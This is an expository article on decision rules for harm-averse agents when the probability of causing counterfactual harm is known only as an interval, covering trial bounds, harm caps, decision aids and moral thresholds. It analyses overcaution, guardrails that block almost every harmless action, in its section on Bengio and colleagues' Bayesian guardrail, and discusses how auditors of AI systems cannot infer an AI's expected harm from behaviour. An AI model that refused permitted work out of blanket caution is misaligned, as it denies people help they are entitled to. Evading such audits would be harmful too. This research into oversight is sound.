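# Decision rules for harm-averse agents when the probability of causing harm is known only as an interval

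## Why the probability of causing harm is often only an interval

A harm-averse agent treats making a person worse off as worse than failing to make them better off by the same amount. Medicine has long held this attitude ("first, do no harm"), and in the early 2020s several groups of statisticians and computer scientists began to build it into the objectives of automated decision systems. To act on it, an agent needs to know how often its act leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so even a perfect experiment usually leaves a range of possible harm probabilities. The act may look good at one end of that range and bad at the other.

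An agent that knows the probability of causing harm only as an interval can choose by quite different rules. It can refuse to act whenever the top of the interval exceeds a fixed cap. It can judge each option by its worst case, or by how far the option might fall short of the best alternative. It can also treat some people and not others, or pick a weight between optimism and caution. These rules often conflict on the same data, but they all start from the same interval, which can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

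### Four types of person

Suppose that for each person, an agent chooses whether to act, and the outcome is either good (1) or bad (0). The usual example is giving a drug to a patient who may live or die. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the agent acts and Y(0) if it does not, but only one of them ever occurs. Since each potential outcome can be good or bad, there are four types of person.

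| Type | Y(1) | Y(0) | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 1 | 0 | B |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | H |
| Fine either way | 1 | 1 | F |
| Badly off either way | 0 | 0 | D |

For these four groups, in the same order, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, call the treatment useful, harmful, harmless and useless. The share H is the counterfactual harm of acting, and B is its counterfactual benefit. (The notion has opponents: Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject it as a guide to decisions, while *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends it as coherent.)

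A patient who dies after taking the drug was harmed by it only if he would have lived without it. If the disease would have killed him anyway, the drug made no difference to him. Hospital records look the same in both cases, so the probability of harm can often be known only as an interval.

An average effect can completely hide how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die on the drug and 10% die on placebo. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of the population and kill a different 10%. A policy maker who counts survivors may see no difference between these cases, but a patient might well see one. Mueller and Pearl add that if the drug also relieves pain, everyone would be glad to have it in the first case, but only people in desperate pain would take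 the gamble in the second. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a commercial example in which a website's click rate is 50% with both the old page and the new one. The new page may have affected nobody, or it may have turned half the users into clickers and the other half into non-clickers.

### From trial results to a harm interval

A randomised trial assigns people to treatment or control by lot, so that each arm is a fair sample of the same population. The treated arm gives p1, the share of people with a good outcome if all are treated, and the control arm gives p0, the share with a good outcome if none are. The people who do well when treated are the helped and the fine-either-way. The people who do well when untreated are the harmed and the fine-either-way. Hence

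p1 = B + F

p0 = H + F

τ = p1 − p0 = B − H

where τ is the average effect. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, credit the last line to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins.

The trial cannot determine H exactly, because populations with different values of H can produce the same results. Consider a population that includes one patient who would survive with or without the drug and one who would die either way. If we replace these two with one patient whom the drug would save and one whom it would kill, the pair still has one survivor if treated and one if untreated. The survival rate in each arm stays the same, even though the drug now harms one more patient and helps one more.

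The harm interval records how far such swapping can go. Fix a value of H, and the other three shares follow: B = τ + H, F = p0 − H and D = 1 − p1 − H. None of the four can be negative, which gives the lower bound L and the upper bound U:

L = max(0, −τ)

U = min(p0, 1 − p1)

The drug can harm only people who would have done well without it, so the share of people harmed cannot exceed p0. Everyone it harms is among the treated people who do badly, so the share harmed also cannot exceed 1 − p1. If treatment lowers the share of good outcomes, the share harmed must be at least as large as that drop, because the people the drug helps can only raise the share of good outcomes.

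The bounds are sharp. Every value from L to U, inclusive, holds in some population that would produce exactly these trial results, so no other analysis of the same two numbers can tighten them. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with first deriving the harm bounds from trial data alone. The matching bounds on benefit are slightly older. Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), first published in 2000, sets the problem up as a linear programme in which the unknown shares are the variables and the trial results constrain their sums. Solving it gives the smallest and largest values that the constraints permit.

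Statisticians call this situation partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind can narrow a quantity only to a set of values. Kallus proves that a trial identifies H exactly only if, in almost every group of people that the data can distinguish, everyone in one of the two arms does well or everyone in it does badly. Such data are unusual. His website example is at the other extreme, with p1 = p0 = 0.5, so H can be anything from 0 to 0.5. It would be 0.25 if the two potential outcomes were statistically independent.

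The four types suggest that each person's outcome with or without the drug is fixed, but a given patient may simply have a 60% chance of recovering on the drug, with no further fact about what would have happened. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) prove that the bounds stay the same when outcomes are random even given all their causes, unless one adds further restrictions on how the randomness works.

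### The trial with 49% and 21% survival

Much of the debate about these bounds concerns a hypothetical trial, introduced by Mueller and Pearl, of a drug for a deadly disease. Of 1,000 men who received the drug, 490 survived, and of 1,000 men who did not, 210 survived. The figures for women are almost the same, at 489 and 210. The survival rates are therefore p1 = 0.49 with the drug and p0 = 0.21 without it, so τ = 0.28. Since τ is positive, the lower bound L on the probability of harm is 0. The upper bound is the smaller of 0.21 and 0.51, so the probability of harm H lies in [0, 0.21]. The probability of benefit B is always 0.28 higher than H, so it lies in [0.28, 0.49].

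The table below shows three populations that would each produce this trial's results, in rounded numbers per 100 patients. In the middle column, the two potential outcomes are independent.

| Type | H at its lowest | Independent outcomes | H at its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 28 | 39 | 49 |
| Harmed | 0 | 11 | 21 |
| Fine either way | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Badly off either way | 51 | 40 | 30 |

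At the lower end of the interval, the drug kills no one. Of every 100 patients, it saves 28, another 21 would have lived anyway, and 51 die with or without it. At the upper end, the drug kills all 21 patients who would have lived without it and saves 49 of the other 79. It therefore changes the outcome for 70 patients in every 100, compared with 28 at the lower end.

For most drugs, H may be well below the upper end of the interval, but the trial provides no evidence of this. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the trial results for women and men differ by a single patient, yet H is 0 for women, the lower end of the interval, and 0.21 for men, the upper end. Mueller and Pearl get these exact values by adding an invented survey of who chooses to take the drug. Extra data like this can shrink the interval, and here it shrinks to a point.

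### What harm aversion does with the interval

An agent that cares only about how many people do well needs to know only τ. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that many people care about something else. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of its untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the people the second one kills would have survived untreated, so its H is 0.1, whereas the first harms nobody. They claim that doctors systematically prefer the first.

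To capture the preference they define a harm-penalised utility. Start with the ordinary utility of the outcome. Then subtract λ times the harm, where the harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under some default action. The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a bad one 0, and let the default be not acting. The expected value of acting is then p1 − λH. The expected value of not acting is just p0, since the default, compared with itself, can never count as harmful. The net value of acting is the difference:

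N(H) = τ − λH

Because τ equals B − H, the quantity τ − λH equals B − (1 + λ)H. The agent therefore acts only if B exceeds (1 + λ)H. With λ = 2, it acts only if more than three people are helped for each person harmed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more general form of the same expression. They assign a gain u_g to treating someone whom the treatment helps, a loss u_l to treating someone whom it harms, and a cost c to every treatment. The net value of treating is then u_g·τ + (u_g − u_l)·H − c. Setting u_g = 1, u_l = 1 + λ and c = 0 gives N(H). If gains and losses weigh the same, the term with H disappears, and a trial provides everything the agent needs. Otherwise the net value also depends on H, multiplied by the difference between u_g and u_l.

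The value of λ is a moral choice that doesn't depend on data. Dawid and Senn use λ = 2 when they discuss the rule, and Watson and Beckers follow them. Richens and colleagues use a much higher value in an example with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, arguing that medical practice requires a high ratio of expected benefit to harm. At λ = 100, the best dose in their model falls from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day.

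With λ = 2, the net value of treating in the trial above falls from 0.28 at H = 0 to 0.28 − 0.42 = −0.14 at H = 0.21, crossing zero at H = 0.14. The agent should therefore give the drug if it harms 10% of patients and withhold it if it harms 18%, but both figures are fully consistent with the trial. Watson and Beckers label this case "undecided" in their results.

### When the interval settles the choice anyway

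Some intervals still settle whether to act. N(H) decreases linearly with H, so its values at L and U show whether acting is justified at every H in the interval, at none, or only at some. Watson and Beckers state the test in terms of the break-even point τ/λ. Treatment is justified if U is below τ/λ and ruled out if L is at or above it. Otherwise the question stays open. The table below keeps λ = 2, and its first and third trials are made up for comparison.

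| p1 | p0 | τ | Harm interval | N at L | N at U | Acting is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | [0, 0.05] | 0.15 | 0.05 | at every H |
| 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 | [0, 0.21] | 0.28 | −0.14 | only for H below 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 | [0.10, 0.50] | −0.30 | −1.10 | at no H |

The first drug has barely half the average effect of the second, yet it is the one the agent can justify giving, because nearly everyone who takes it does well and so few people can have been harmed. Harm is also limited when almost nobody survives the condition untreated, since p0 is then tiny and a treatment can harm only those who would have survived without it. A large average effect helps too, because the upper bound is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, which cannot exceed their average, (1 − τ)/2. At λ = 2, acting is therefore justified whenever a trial's average effect is above one half,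 whatever the two survival rates are.

When the agent has only trial results, the sign of τ partly determines the decision. If τ is negative, L equals −τ, and even in the most favourable case N(L) = (1 + λ)τ is below zero, so no agent, harm-averse or not, has reason to act. If τ is zero, acting can at best tie with not acting. If τ is positive, L is 0 and N(L) equals τ, so the trial results can justify acting or leave the question open, but they can never rule acting out. To reject with certainty a treatment that has a positive average effect, the agent needs further information that raises the lower bound above zero, as the survey did for men.

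How often the interval leaves the decision open depends on λ. If λ is below τ/U, acting is justified at every value in the interval. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, τ/U is 0.28/0.21, or about 1.33, so an agent with λ = 1 treats. At λ = 100, the break-even point drops to H = 0.0028, and the interval would justify treatment only if its upper bound were below that. Agents with mild harm aversion will therefore seldom need a special decision rule, while strongly harm-averse agents will need one almost every time a treatment works on average.

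### Three kinds of ignorance

Whether more data would help an agent that does not know H depends on what is missing: enough people, a sound comparison between treated and untreated people, or the pairing of treated and untreated outcomes for the same person.

Sampling error arises because a trial includes only a limited number of people. With 1,000 men in each arm, the conventional 95% confidence interval for τ in the example runs from about 0.24 to 0.32, and the one for p0 from about 0.185 to 0.235. The ends of the harm interval are also estimates, so they have sampling error too. A trial a hundred times as large would cut the margin on τ from 0.04 to 0.004, but the harm interval would still run from 0 to 0.21, with its ends estimated more precisely. Kallus therefore treats sampling error separately from the width of the harm interval. He first derives the bounds as if the data were infinite,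 then puts confidence intervals around the endpoints to account for the finite sample.

An unidentified average effect is a different problem, and a larger sample does not solve it. Suppose nobody had run a trial, and the agent had only Mueller and Pearl's survey of 2,000 men, of whom 1,400 chose the drug and 600 avoided it. In each group 70% survived, even though the trial on the same population shows that the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points. The survey hides this gain because the men who chose the drug were not like the men who avoided it. Men who took the drug and lived make up 49% of the total. The 30% who avoided it might all have lived on it, or all have died, so p1 lies between 0.49 and 0.79. By the same reasoning, p0 lies between 0.21 and 0.91. These are the bounds that Tian and Pearl give for purely observational data, and they leave τ anywhere from −0.42 to 0.58.

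Randomisation removes confounding, provided that people take the treatment they are assigned. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl 2013, first published in 1994) examines trials in which some people do not. The patients who stop taking a drug may be those who would have reacted badly to it, in which case comparing people who took the drug with people who did not overstates what it would do for everyone. Balke and Pearl show how to compute bounds on the average effect that hold whatever the link between compliance and response. Where feasible, the remedy is a trial with full compliance.

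The joint distribution of potential outcomes, meaning how Y(1) and Y(0) pair up within the same people, is also unknown. A trial estimates the two separately, from different people, but H depends on how they pair. More participants yield more single outcomes, and better randomisation and compliance make the two arms fairer samples, but none of these improvements reveals both outcomes for the same person. Dawid and Senn go further than most, arguing that the effect on an individual patient is unknown before the treatment decision and stays unknown after the outcome is observed. Tian and Pearl likewise treat confounding and the unknown process that generates the outcomes as separate obstacles, the second of which remains undiminished when there is no confounding.

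In an example from Balke and Pearl, the missing fact is why Bob sometimes stays away from parties that Ann attends. He comes 90% of the time when Ann comes, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Tonight both are absent. If he misses her parties because of illness or a deadline, the probability that he would have come if Ann had is 0.9. But suppose he misses them only when he is angry with her, and when angry he does the opposite of whatever she does. Then their joint absence proves that he is not angry tonight, so he would certainly have come if she had. Both explanations fit the same attendance record, so the record alone can't determine which probability is right.

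Every probability of harm H between the bounds L and U fits the trial data equally well, whereas in a confidence interval values near the middle fit better than values near the edges. Where the true value lies depends on a parameter that Sarvet and Stensrud describe as "completely uninformed by the observed data". An agent can still place a probability distribution over the interval, but must base it mostly on something other than the trial. An agent that has no such distribution, or declines to adopt one, faces what decision theorists call ambiguity.

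## Fixed caps on the highest or lowest possible harm

The simplest way to act on a harm interval is to compare one of its ends with a fixed number. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the agent will tolerate, say 0.05. The agent can then adopt either of two rules:

- **Strict cap:** act only if U is at most ε.
- **Lenient cap:** refuse to act only if L exceeds ε.

The rules agree if the agent knows H exactly, since L and U are then equal, or if the whole interval lies on one side of ε. When ε falls inside the interval, the strict cap forbids the act and the lenient cap permits it. The strict cap therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, who must show that the harm is low enough, while the lenient cap requires whoever objects to prove that it is too high.

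The table applies both caps, with ε = 0.05, to seven trials. The 0.49/0.21 trial is Mueller and Pearl's, and the others are made up.

| p1 | p0 | Harm interval | Strict cap | Lenient cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | [0, 0.05] | permits | permits |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | [0, 0.10] | forbids | permits |
| 0.49 | 0.21 | [0, 0.21] | forbids | permits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | [0, 0.50] | forbids | permits |
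| 0.46 | 0.50 | [0.04, 0.50] | forbids | permits |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | [0.10, 0.50] | forbids | forbids |
| 0 | 0.05 | [0.05, 0.05] | permits | permits |

The drug in the last row kills the few patients who would have lived without it and saves nobody, yet it passes both tests, because a cap takes no account of benefit. An agent therefore has to combine a cap with an objective, such as choosing the permitted option with the highest survival rate.

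### Why the strict cap paralyses

Since U is the smaller of p0 and 1 − p1, a treatment meets a strict cap of 0.05 only if p0 is at most 0.05 or p1 is at least 0.95, meaning that almost everyone does badly without the treatment or almost everyone does well with it. If we drew pairs of survival rates uniformly at random and kept those where treatment raises survival, only 19% of the remaining pairs would meet the cap.

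The drug in the second row raises survival from 10% to 90%, but the strict cap forbids it because it might kill the 10% who would have survived without it. A harm-averse agent that weighs harm against benefit would approve the drug with λ = 2, because its net value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 even if H is as high as the trial allows. The worst case would be negative only if λ exceeded 8.

The cap doesn't count the people whom a refused treatment would have saved. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, the drug would save at least 28 patients in every 100, and possibly 49. When Ben-Michael and colleagues apply their decision rules to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, they find a trade-off between the worst-case share of patients that a policy harms and the worst-case share that it fails to save. A strict cap limits the first share however large the second becomes.

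The cap can even forbid an act that changes nothing. Suppose that half of all patients recover on a certain pill, and a hospital considers switching to an identical pill from another bottle. Here p1 = p0 = 0.5, so U = 0.5 and the strict cap forbids the switch. The switch harms nobody, but a trial comparing the two bottles would give the same results if the new pill cured exactly the patients the old one didn't. The cap would also forbid a switch from the second bottle to the first, so the hospital would have to keep whichever it started with.

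Raising the cap doesn't fix this. To permit the switch to the identical pill, ε would have to be at least 0.5. But U never exceeds 0.5 when the average effect is zero or positive, so that cap would permit every treatment that doesn't lower the survival rate, including those that might kill many people. A cap that rises with the expected benefit, as in one form of maximin, would at least permit the drug that raises survival from 10% to 90%. An agent that knows the pills are chemically identical can set H to zero, but that knowledge comes from chemistry rather than the trial.

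### What the lenient cap lets through

With trial data alone, L exceeds ε only if treatment lowers the survival rate by more than ε, so the lenient cap just tests the average effect. Drug trials use much the same test, called a non-inferiority test, to check that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an old one. The lenient cap is therefore an odd rule for an agent that is supposed to care about harm over and above the average effect.

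The 0.49/0.21 trial passes the lenient cap at every ε, including zero. It would pass even if the drug killed all 21 patients in 100 who would have lived without it. A treatment that saved half the population and killed the other half would also pass, since its average effect is zero. The lenient cap also permits some treatments that are bad on average. In the fifth row of the table, survival falls from 50% to 46%, so the treatment must harm more people than it helps.

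The lenient cap can rule out more treatments when other evidence raises L above what the trial alone can show. Mueller and Pearl's invented survey puts H at exactly 0.21 for men and 0 for women. Both caps would then forbid the drug for men and permit it for women. So the trouble with each cap comes from the width of the interval, which designers know enough to narrow in some applications.

### Capping the harm of a decision aid

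In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) cap counterfactual harm itself. Their system helps a person choose the right label for something, such as a distorted photograph. A classifier ranks the possible labels, and the person must choose from a shortlist of the highest-ranked ones, called a prediction set. The designer controls the shortlist's length with a threshold between 0 and 1. At 0 the person sees only the top-ranked label, and at 1 they see every label, which amounts to working alone.

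Removing wrong labels makes the task easier, so shortlists can raise average accuracy. But the system sometimes removes the right label, and then a person who would have chosen it no longer can. The potential outcome Y(0) is 1 if the person is right alone, and Y(1) is 1 if the person is right with the shortlist. H is the share of cases in which the person would be right alone and wrong with the shortlist.

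This harm can arise in two ways. First, the shortlist may omit the right label, so anyone who would have found it alone is bound to fail. The designer can count these cases without deploying the system, by collecting answers from people working alone and computing the shortlist for each image. Second, the shortlist may include the right label but still lead the person to a mistake they would not have made with the full list. No one can measure how often this happens, because a person who has answered a question with one list cannot answer it afresh with the other.

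Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions to deal with the second kind of harm. Both are versions of the idea that a shorter list is easier to choose from, provided it contains the right label.

*Counterfactual monotonicity* assumes that every individual who picks the right label from a longer list would also have picked it from a shorter list containing that label. This rules out the second kind of harm, so H equals the share of cases of the first kind, which the data identify exactly. No experiment can test the assumption, and Straitouri and colleagues advise caution in using it where the stakes are high.

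*Interventional monotonicity* is a weaker claim about success rates. For images with the same features and the same right label, people succeed at least as often with the shorter list. Researchers can test this by giving different lists to different people, and Straitouri and colleagues found that it held in their data as long as the images were not too easy. But it narrows H only to an interval:

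- L is the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the shortlist omits the right label.
- U is L plus the share of cases in which the person is wrong alone and the shortlist includes the right label.

The reasoning behind U has two steps. When the right label is on the shortlist, everyone the system harms gets the answer wrong with the system. By assumption, no more people get it wrong with the system than would get it wrong alone, and the designer can count how many would get it wrong alone.

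L is usually above zero here, even when the system improves average accuracy, because the designer can see which labels the system removes. A lenient cap therefore places some constraint on this system, although it placed none on the drug. Straitouri and colleagues mainly study this lenient cap. Under counterfactual monotonicity, H equals the L obtained under the weaker assumption, so a designer who caps this number but accepts only the weaker assumption is using a lenient cap.

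To choose the threshold, they use a method called conformal risk control. The designer starts with n calibration images for which both the right label and a person's unaided answer are available. For each threshold, let h be the share of these images that the person got right and for which the shortlist omits the right label. The designer accepts the threshold if

(n·h + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 counts the unseen image as a case of harm. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the expected harm on a new image is at most ε, averaged over the draw of both the calibration images and the new one. Longer lists can only reduce this kind of harm, so the designer may use any threshold above the lowest acceptable one. To cap U instead, the designer divides ε between U's two parts. As the lists get longer, the first part shrinks and the second grows, so the acceptable thresholds, if there are any, lie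 between two limits.

In their first experiment, Straitouri and colleagues used 32,431 answers from 145 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. They paired these answers with five classifiers and set caps of 0.01 and 0.05. They used 10% of the images for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated the procedure 50 times. Because the people had answered without shortlists, the researchers used a statistical model to predict how accurate people would have been with them. They did not need this model for a second dataset, which contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who did use shortlists.

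Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. The thresholds the method selected usually kept harm under the cap. The method also rejected some acceptable thresholds, but did so less often when it had more calibration images. On the most distorted images in the experiment, the most accurate thresholds exceeded the 0.01 cap, so a designer who keeps to that cap must accept fewer correct answers. There was hardly any trade-off on the easier images. However, all the harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity. If shortlists sometimes mislead people who would have been right on their own, the true harm is higher, and the experiment could not have detected the additional harm.

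Straitouri and colleagues also tried capping U, and their real data showed the same problem as the identical pill example. On the most distorted images, for a widely used classifier called VGG19, U was about 0.23 at every threshold, even at 1, where the system removes no labels and so harms nobody. When the shortlist contains every label, the first part of U is zero and the second is the share of images that people get wrong by themselves. That share was about 23%, since unaided accuracy on these images was 77.1%. A strict cap of 0.05 would therefore reject every version of this system, including the one that removes no labels. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the bounds is often large and suggest looking for other plausible assumptions that would narrow it.

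### Capping the chance of a bad event

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that checks each action an AI system is considering and blocks it if the risk is too high. They also call this risk the probability of harm, but they count any violation of a safety specification as harm, whether or not it would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In the notation used here, they cap the chance of a bad outcome, 1 − p1, whereas Straitouri and colleagues cap H.

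Nobody knows which theory of the world is correct, and different theories assign different risks to the same action. As an illustration, suppose each member of a committee of wise people holds a different theory, and all the theories are equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote would underestimate the risk if that member were in a minority that predicted a higher risk than the others. If the committee adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, the true risk cannot be greater. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail should exclude those that the evidence has made very unlikely.

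They prove two main versions of this bound. Both assume that the AI's prior gives the true theory some positive probability.

The first version applies when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the risk it assigns to the action, then selects the theory with the highest product. Once there are enough data, the risk that the selected theory assigns is at least as high as the true risk. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

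The second version drops the assumption of independent draws, which an AI that learns while acting will usually violate. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk that any of the kept theories assigns. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every time step.

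A low α keeps more theories under consideration, which makes the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action gives a noisy reward whose average depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but if a single reward exceeds a fixed level, the game explodes and the episode ends. This mimics a conflict between what the user wants and safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every action.

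When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. For values in between, it did about as well as a much simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all the theories, sometimes earning less with more deaths and sometimes earning more with fewer deaths. With a risk limit of 0.1 per action, many agents died even under a guardrail that used the true theory, because taking a 0.1 risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of death.

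The formal guarantee applies only at cautious settings of α. The agent begins with 1,024 equally likely strings, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below roughly 0.00005. As α decreases, the guardrail comes to block nearly every action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, noting that some simple theories might keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the agent collects. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

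### Why the two kinds of cap paralyse differently

If an AI's refusal is completely safe, capping the chance of a bad event is the same as capping counterfactual harm. When inaction always ends well, p0 = 1, and L and U both equal 1 − p1, because every bad outcome is one that the act caused. This holds in the simulated game, where ending the episode cannot cause an explosion, and it is a natural assumption for a chatbot that can decline to answer a question about explosives. The pairing of potential outcomes then no longer matters, and the agent is uncertain only about p1. More data can reduce that uncertainty, at least where the competing theories predict different observations.

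The two caps diverge when inaction is dangerous. In the 0.49/0.21 trial, 51% of treated patients die and 79% of untreated patients die, so a cap of 0.05 on bad events forbids both giving the drug and withholding it. This cap is harder to satisfy than the strict cap on counterfactual harm, because H can never exceed 1 − p1, a treated patient's chance of dying. Under it, doctors could give a drug to dying patients only if at least 95% of them would recover.

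On the other hand, a cap on bad events treats identical options the same way. If half of patients fail to recover on either pill, the cap forbids both pills or, with a looser limit, permits both, regardless of which one the hospital bought first. A trial can also measure 1 − p1 to any desired precision, whereas the paralysis in the identical-pill case persists even with unlimited data.

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, so a designer could use counterfactual harm in their guardrail. Two theories of the drug could then both predict survival rates of 49% and 21%, one with H = 0 and the other with H = 0.21, and no trial result could favour one over the other. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar tie between a theory about when harm occurs and one about when it is recorded as occurring, which the data cannot distinguish as long as the recording works. With a low enough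 α, the guardrail would keep both theories of the drug and act on the one with H = 0.21, so it would again amount to the strict cap.

### What an outsider can infer about an AI's expected harm

Someone other than the agent may want to enforce a cap. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI system expects its actions to harm people, but can observe only its decisions and their results. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much such an observer can infer.

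They treat the AI as if it chose its actions using an internal model of the world, and they assume that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it predicts the true distribution of outcomes for each decision. They consider this reasonable for a system that learned by trial and error in the relevant environment. If the AI tries both options often enough, the auditor can estimate p1 and p0, and grounding implies that the AI's model contains the same figures. But grounding does not determine how the model pairs the outcomes of the two options. If an AI gives the drug in the 0.49/0.21 trial, its model may predict that the drug harms nobody or that it kills 21 patients in every 100, and the AI's behaviour could be the same either way.

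The paper's definition of expected harm is the same as H, except that the probabilities come from the AI's model. The AI's expected harm therefore lies in the usual interval, from max(0, p0 − p1) to min(p0, 1 − p1). The theorem printed in the June 2025 version instead gives a lower bound of max(0, p1 + p0 − 1) and an upper bound of min(p1, p0), which are bounds on the share of people who do well either way. The two formulas agree for the 0.49/0.21 trial, but not in general. For two identical options that each succeed 90% of the time, the printed formula puts the harm of switching at 0.8 or more, while the definition allows at most 0.1. The error doesn't affect the broader point that behaviour leaves the AI's expected harm uncertain.

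An auditor with a cap therefore faces the same choice as the agent did. If the AI has to prove that the harm it expects is within the cap, it will usually fail, even when it only swaps identical pills. If the auditor has to prove that the expected harm exceeds the cap, he can never do so from behaviour alone as long as the AI's actions leave people no worse off on average. The AI's choices don't help him either, because Bellot and colleagues assume that it maximises its expected utility, here the chance of a good outcome. It gives the drug because 0.49 exceeds 0.21, whatever it expects H to be. A harm-averse AI with a known λ would reveal more, since it would give the drug only if it expected H to be below τ/λ.

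The range of possible beliefs gets even wider if the assumptions fail, as when the AI's model matches the environment only roughly or the AI pursues a proxy for the outcome that the auditor measures. Bellot and colleagues also leave out anything the AI says about its own plans, because its words may not match its actions. They argue that their results strengthen the case for designing AI systems with explicit world models, or for finding ways to infer the models that systems already have. An auditor who could read the model would see how it pairs the outcomes and would know what harm the AI expects, but the true value of H could still be anywhere in the interval.

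## Moral prohibitions on harming under uncertainty

Fixed caps on harm resemble the rules in everyday morality that philosophers call constraints. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save several others, and some think no amount of good could justify it. Philosophers call moral theories that include constraints deontological. An absolutist accepts at least one constraint that no benefit can override.

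Constraints are easiest to apply when the agent knows what the act will do. A doctor who prescribes the drug from the 0.49/0.21 trial doesn't know whether it will kill her patient, only that the probability is between 0 and 0.21. Constraints are hard to apply even when the agent knows the exact probability, so it helps to begin with that case.

### From a prohibition to a threshold

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what an absolutist should say about an act that has probability p of breaking a constraint. If the act is wrong whenever p is above zero, the constraint rules out almost everything, because almost any act has some tiny chance of breaking almost any rule. For example, any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten making. If the constraint applies only when p equals 1, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is completely certain.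 The remaining option is a threshold t between 0 and 1, above which the act is wrong however much good it would do and below which a large enough benefit can justify it.

It seems arbitrary to permit an act with a 0.27 chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbid one with a 0.28 chance. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney responds by deriving a specific threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. This principle rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

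Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise is the best outcome, breaking one is the worst, and if you made no promise, the game is better than painting. Let p be the probability that you promised. Painting has probability p of being at least as good as going to the game without breaking a promise, while going to the game has probability 1 − p. If p is 0.5 or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level of value, so you must paint. If p is 0.49, the game is more likely to reach one of those levels, and the principle no longer determines what you should do.

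Tarsney presents 0.5 as a minimum standard of caution, but it is a very weak one. The same threshold applies to white lies and killings, and it doesn't rule out a judge convicting someone who has a 0.49 chance of being innocent, which is surely wrong. Deontologists can adopt lower thresholds for graver wrongs, but stochastic dominance doesn't determine those thresholds in simple cases like this one.

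### Two permissible acts that make an impermissible pair

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem that affects thresholds of any value. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. According to the moral theory you accept, you ought to kill someone who is trying to murder ten people, but you may never kill someone who is merely oblivious. You can't tell which kind of person either skier is. If the threshold is 0.05 and each skier has an independent 0.04 chance of being innocent, the argument runs as follows:

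1. An act is wrong if its chance of killing an innocent person is above 0.05.
2. If the chance is below 0.05, saving ten lives justifies the act.
3. Shooting the first skier carries a 0.04 chance, so you may shoot him whether or not you shoot the second.
4. By the same reasoning, you may shoot the second whether or not you shoot the first.
5. Shooting both carries a chance of 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078, of killing at least one innocent person.
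6. Therefore you may not shoot both.
7. But if each of two acts is right whether or not you perform the other, then it is right to perform both.

The last statement, which Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", contradicts the sixth. The last statement applies only when each action is permissible whether or not you perform the other. Huemer imagines a bomb that you can defuse by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if you cut both. Either cut is permissible alone, but not once you have made the other, so the bomb is not a counterexample. The skiers' case is different because shooting one skier doesn't change what shooting the other would do.

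Jackson and Smith describe a case that counts against simply giving up the seventh statement. A good enough marksman could hit both skiers with a single bullet. That shot would exceed the threshold, while two shots a second apart would each fall below it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters morally.

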